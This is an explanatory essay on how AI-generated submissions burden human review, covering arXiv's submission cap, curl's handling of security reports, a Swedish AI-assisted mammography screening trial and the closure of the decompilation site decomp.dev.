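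The total may also be the wrong measure. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If the cap stops those authors, it could save moderators considerable work while hardly changing the total. Moderators' hours or papers' waiting times would be more informative.

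The cap was at least the fourth restriction in about a year. arXiv had already stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, started requiring new authors to get an established author's endorsement, and announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now lets the supply of volunteer moderators determine how much science it posts. Researchers who use AI to get from a question to a result in days will reach the cap with good papers, and rejected papers count towards it too. These are real drawbacks, but moderators' time already limited what arXiv could post before the cap. Dietterich says good papers could be delayed for days or weeks because of the flood of submissions. The cap shifts more of the waiting to the people who submit the most, which seems fairer than making everyone wait, although it treats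 productive and careless researchers alike. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

### Better reports, more work

The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, has about 30 billion installations and a small team of maintainers. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw. The project used to pay for valid reports, from $500 for a minor flaw up to $10,000 for a critical one. Curl's founder Daniel Stenberg told LWN, a news site about open-source software, that about one report in six used to describe a real flaw. After AI-written reports began to arrive, the share fell to one in 20 or 30.

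curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, blamed the rewards for encouraging people to make up problems. This was a reasonable response to false reports, which cost almost nothing to produce and a good deal of time to refute.

The reports then improved, but the maintainers' workload grew. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that their quality was higher than ever. For each real flaw, the team must verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. Suppose a false report takes one hour to dismiss and a real one takes ten hours to handle. If 4% of reports are real, 100 reports take 136 hours. If 15% are real, they take 235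 hours. Filtering out false reports therefore isn't enough when a team gets more real ones than it can handle.

Reports also came in bursts. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026 describes a day on which 18 arrived, as many as curl used to get in two months. The curl team had assessed most of them within four days. At its normal capacity, a team that gets one report a day on average and can handle 1.5 would take 36 days to clear 18 extra reports, and a team that can handle only 1.1 would take 180. People can exceed their normal capacity for a while by working longer hours, but Stenberg was already working more than ever before, and his wife had told him she was worried about it.

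Minor reports are hard to turn away, even though many describe odd combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Security flaws get public identification numbers, and a reporter can appeal if a project refuses to issue one. In one appeal that began in February 2026, Stenberg had to give the same explanation three times before the organisation in charge agreed with curl in June.

In July the team accepted security reports only from customers with support contracts. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing new features. Other queues grew a little during the break and returned to normal afterwards. Stenberg did not know whether attackers had benefited but would have been surprised if they had.

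A later report illustrates the risk better. On 15 September, curl received details of a flaw that could, in rare circumstances, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. A researcher at Anthropic had found it with an AI scanner, and curl's team confirmed it within hours. If the report had arrived in early July, it would have waited about a month. Curl released the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 other vulnerabilities.

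Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor and medium flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent submissions were less severe than the flaws it still handles privately. Stenberg hopes to share the work among more people, though he doesn't expect each report to take less work. However, attackers can read about these flaws before most users have the fix. Unlike the other remedies, this one tries to increase the number of reviewers, and it will work only if enough outsiders who know the code take part.

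### Where filtering saved reviewers' time

The best evidence that a machine can safely reduce people's workload comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, first reported in 2023. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest score, and one radiologist read each of the others.

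Each group had about 40,000 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the ordinary group. They found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other.

These figures couldn't rule out that the single readings had missed more cancers, because nobody knew how many there were. Some missed cancers are diagnosed before the next screening, so the researchers also followed the women. In results published in 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the ordinary group. That is good evidence that the filter saved work without causing more cancers to be missed. Radiologists could also see the software's scores and the areas it had marked, and this help may explain the extra cancers they found better than the new division of labour does. Because every mammogram still had one human reader, the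 trial doesn't support letting the software dismiss images by itself.

Filtering has also saved time in Euclid's search for gravitational lenses and on Community Notes, where X's AI writer discards its weak drafts. But neither case has a follow-up like the Swedish one, so nobody knows how many good items the filters rejected.

For curl, the value of AI screening depends on what the team is looking for. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes 45 findings from an AI scanner. Five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs and one was completely wrong. So 91% of the findings pointed to something worth fixing, but a security team would have had to read an average of nine findings per vulnerability. AI tools also comment on proposed changes to curl before people merge them. Stenberg says this catches bugs the team would otherwise have let in, which should mean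 fewer reports later. Because these tools add to human review rather than replace it, they may not save time in the short run.

### When volunteers lose the rewarding work

A team's capacity also depends on how many people stay. If 50 volunteers each make 20 checks a day and the load is 80% of their capacity, losing ten of them raises it to 100%. Volunteers take part because they find the work interesting or worthwhile, and AI can change how they feel about it.

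The clearest recent case is decomp.dev, a website that tracked volunteers' progress in decompiling video games. Decompiling a game means working backwards from the finished program to readable source code, which used to take several people years for a medium-sized game. On 15 October 2026 the site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced that it would shut down. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that AI models had made decompiling so easy that the site could no longer identify which projects people were leading.

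According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter thinks AI can speed up decompilation considerably when people use it well. The trouble came from people who copied unfinished projects, had AI complete them and contributed nothing back. Others submitted AI-written code without checking its quality, which left that work to the volunteers.

The site's reward system also stopped working. The site showed what percentage of each game volunteers had decompiled, and watching the figure rise kept them motivated when every fraction of a percent took effort. Once anyone could raise it by paying for more AI output, Encounter wrote, it became "a hollow numbers game". The figure could still be accurate, but it no longer reflected volunteers' skill or persistence. Many volunteers had also wanted to learn how the games worked, and they don't learn that from a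 finished copy made by an AI model.

*The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that some decompilation communities have given up altogether. This is worrying, but the article doesn't measure how many people left. The administrator of decomp.dev decided to close it, and some volunteers may have carried on elsewhere or started using AI themselves. Decompilation is also unusual in that AI can now do nearly all of it.

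Evidence from other projects is mixed. Human participation in Community Notes was already falling before AI writers arrived. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers came back more often when told, truthfully, that they were needed for the hard galaxies, and their answers still affected the result. On decomp.dev, someone with an AI subscription could finish a project before the volunteers who had started it. A project that wants to keep its reviewers probably has to leave them work that is both interesting and needed, which gets harder as the machines improve.
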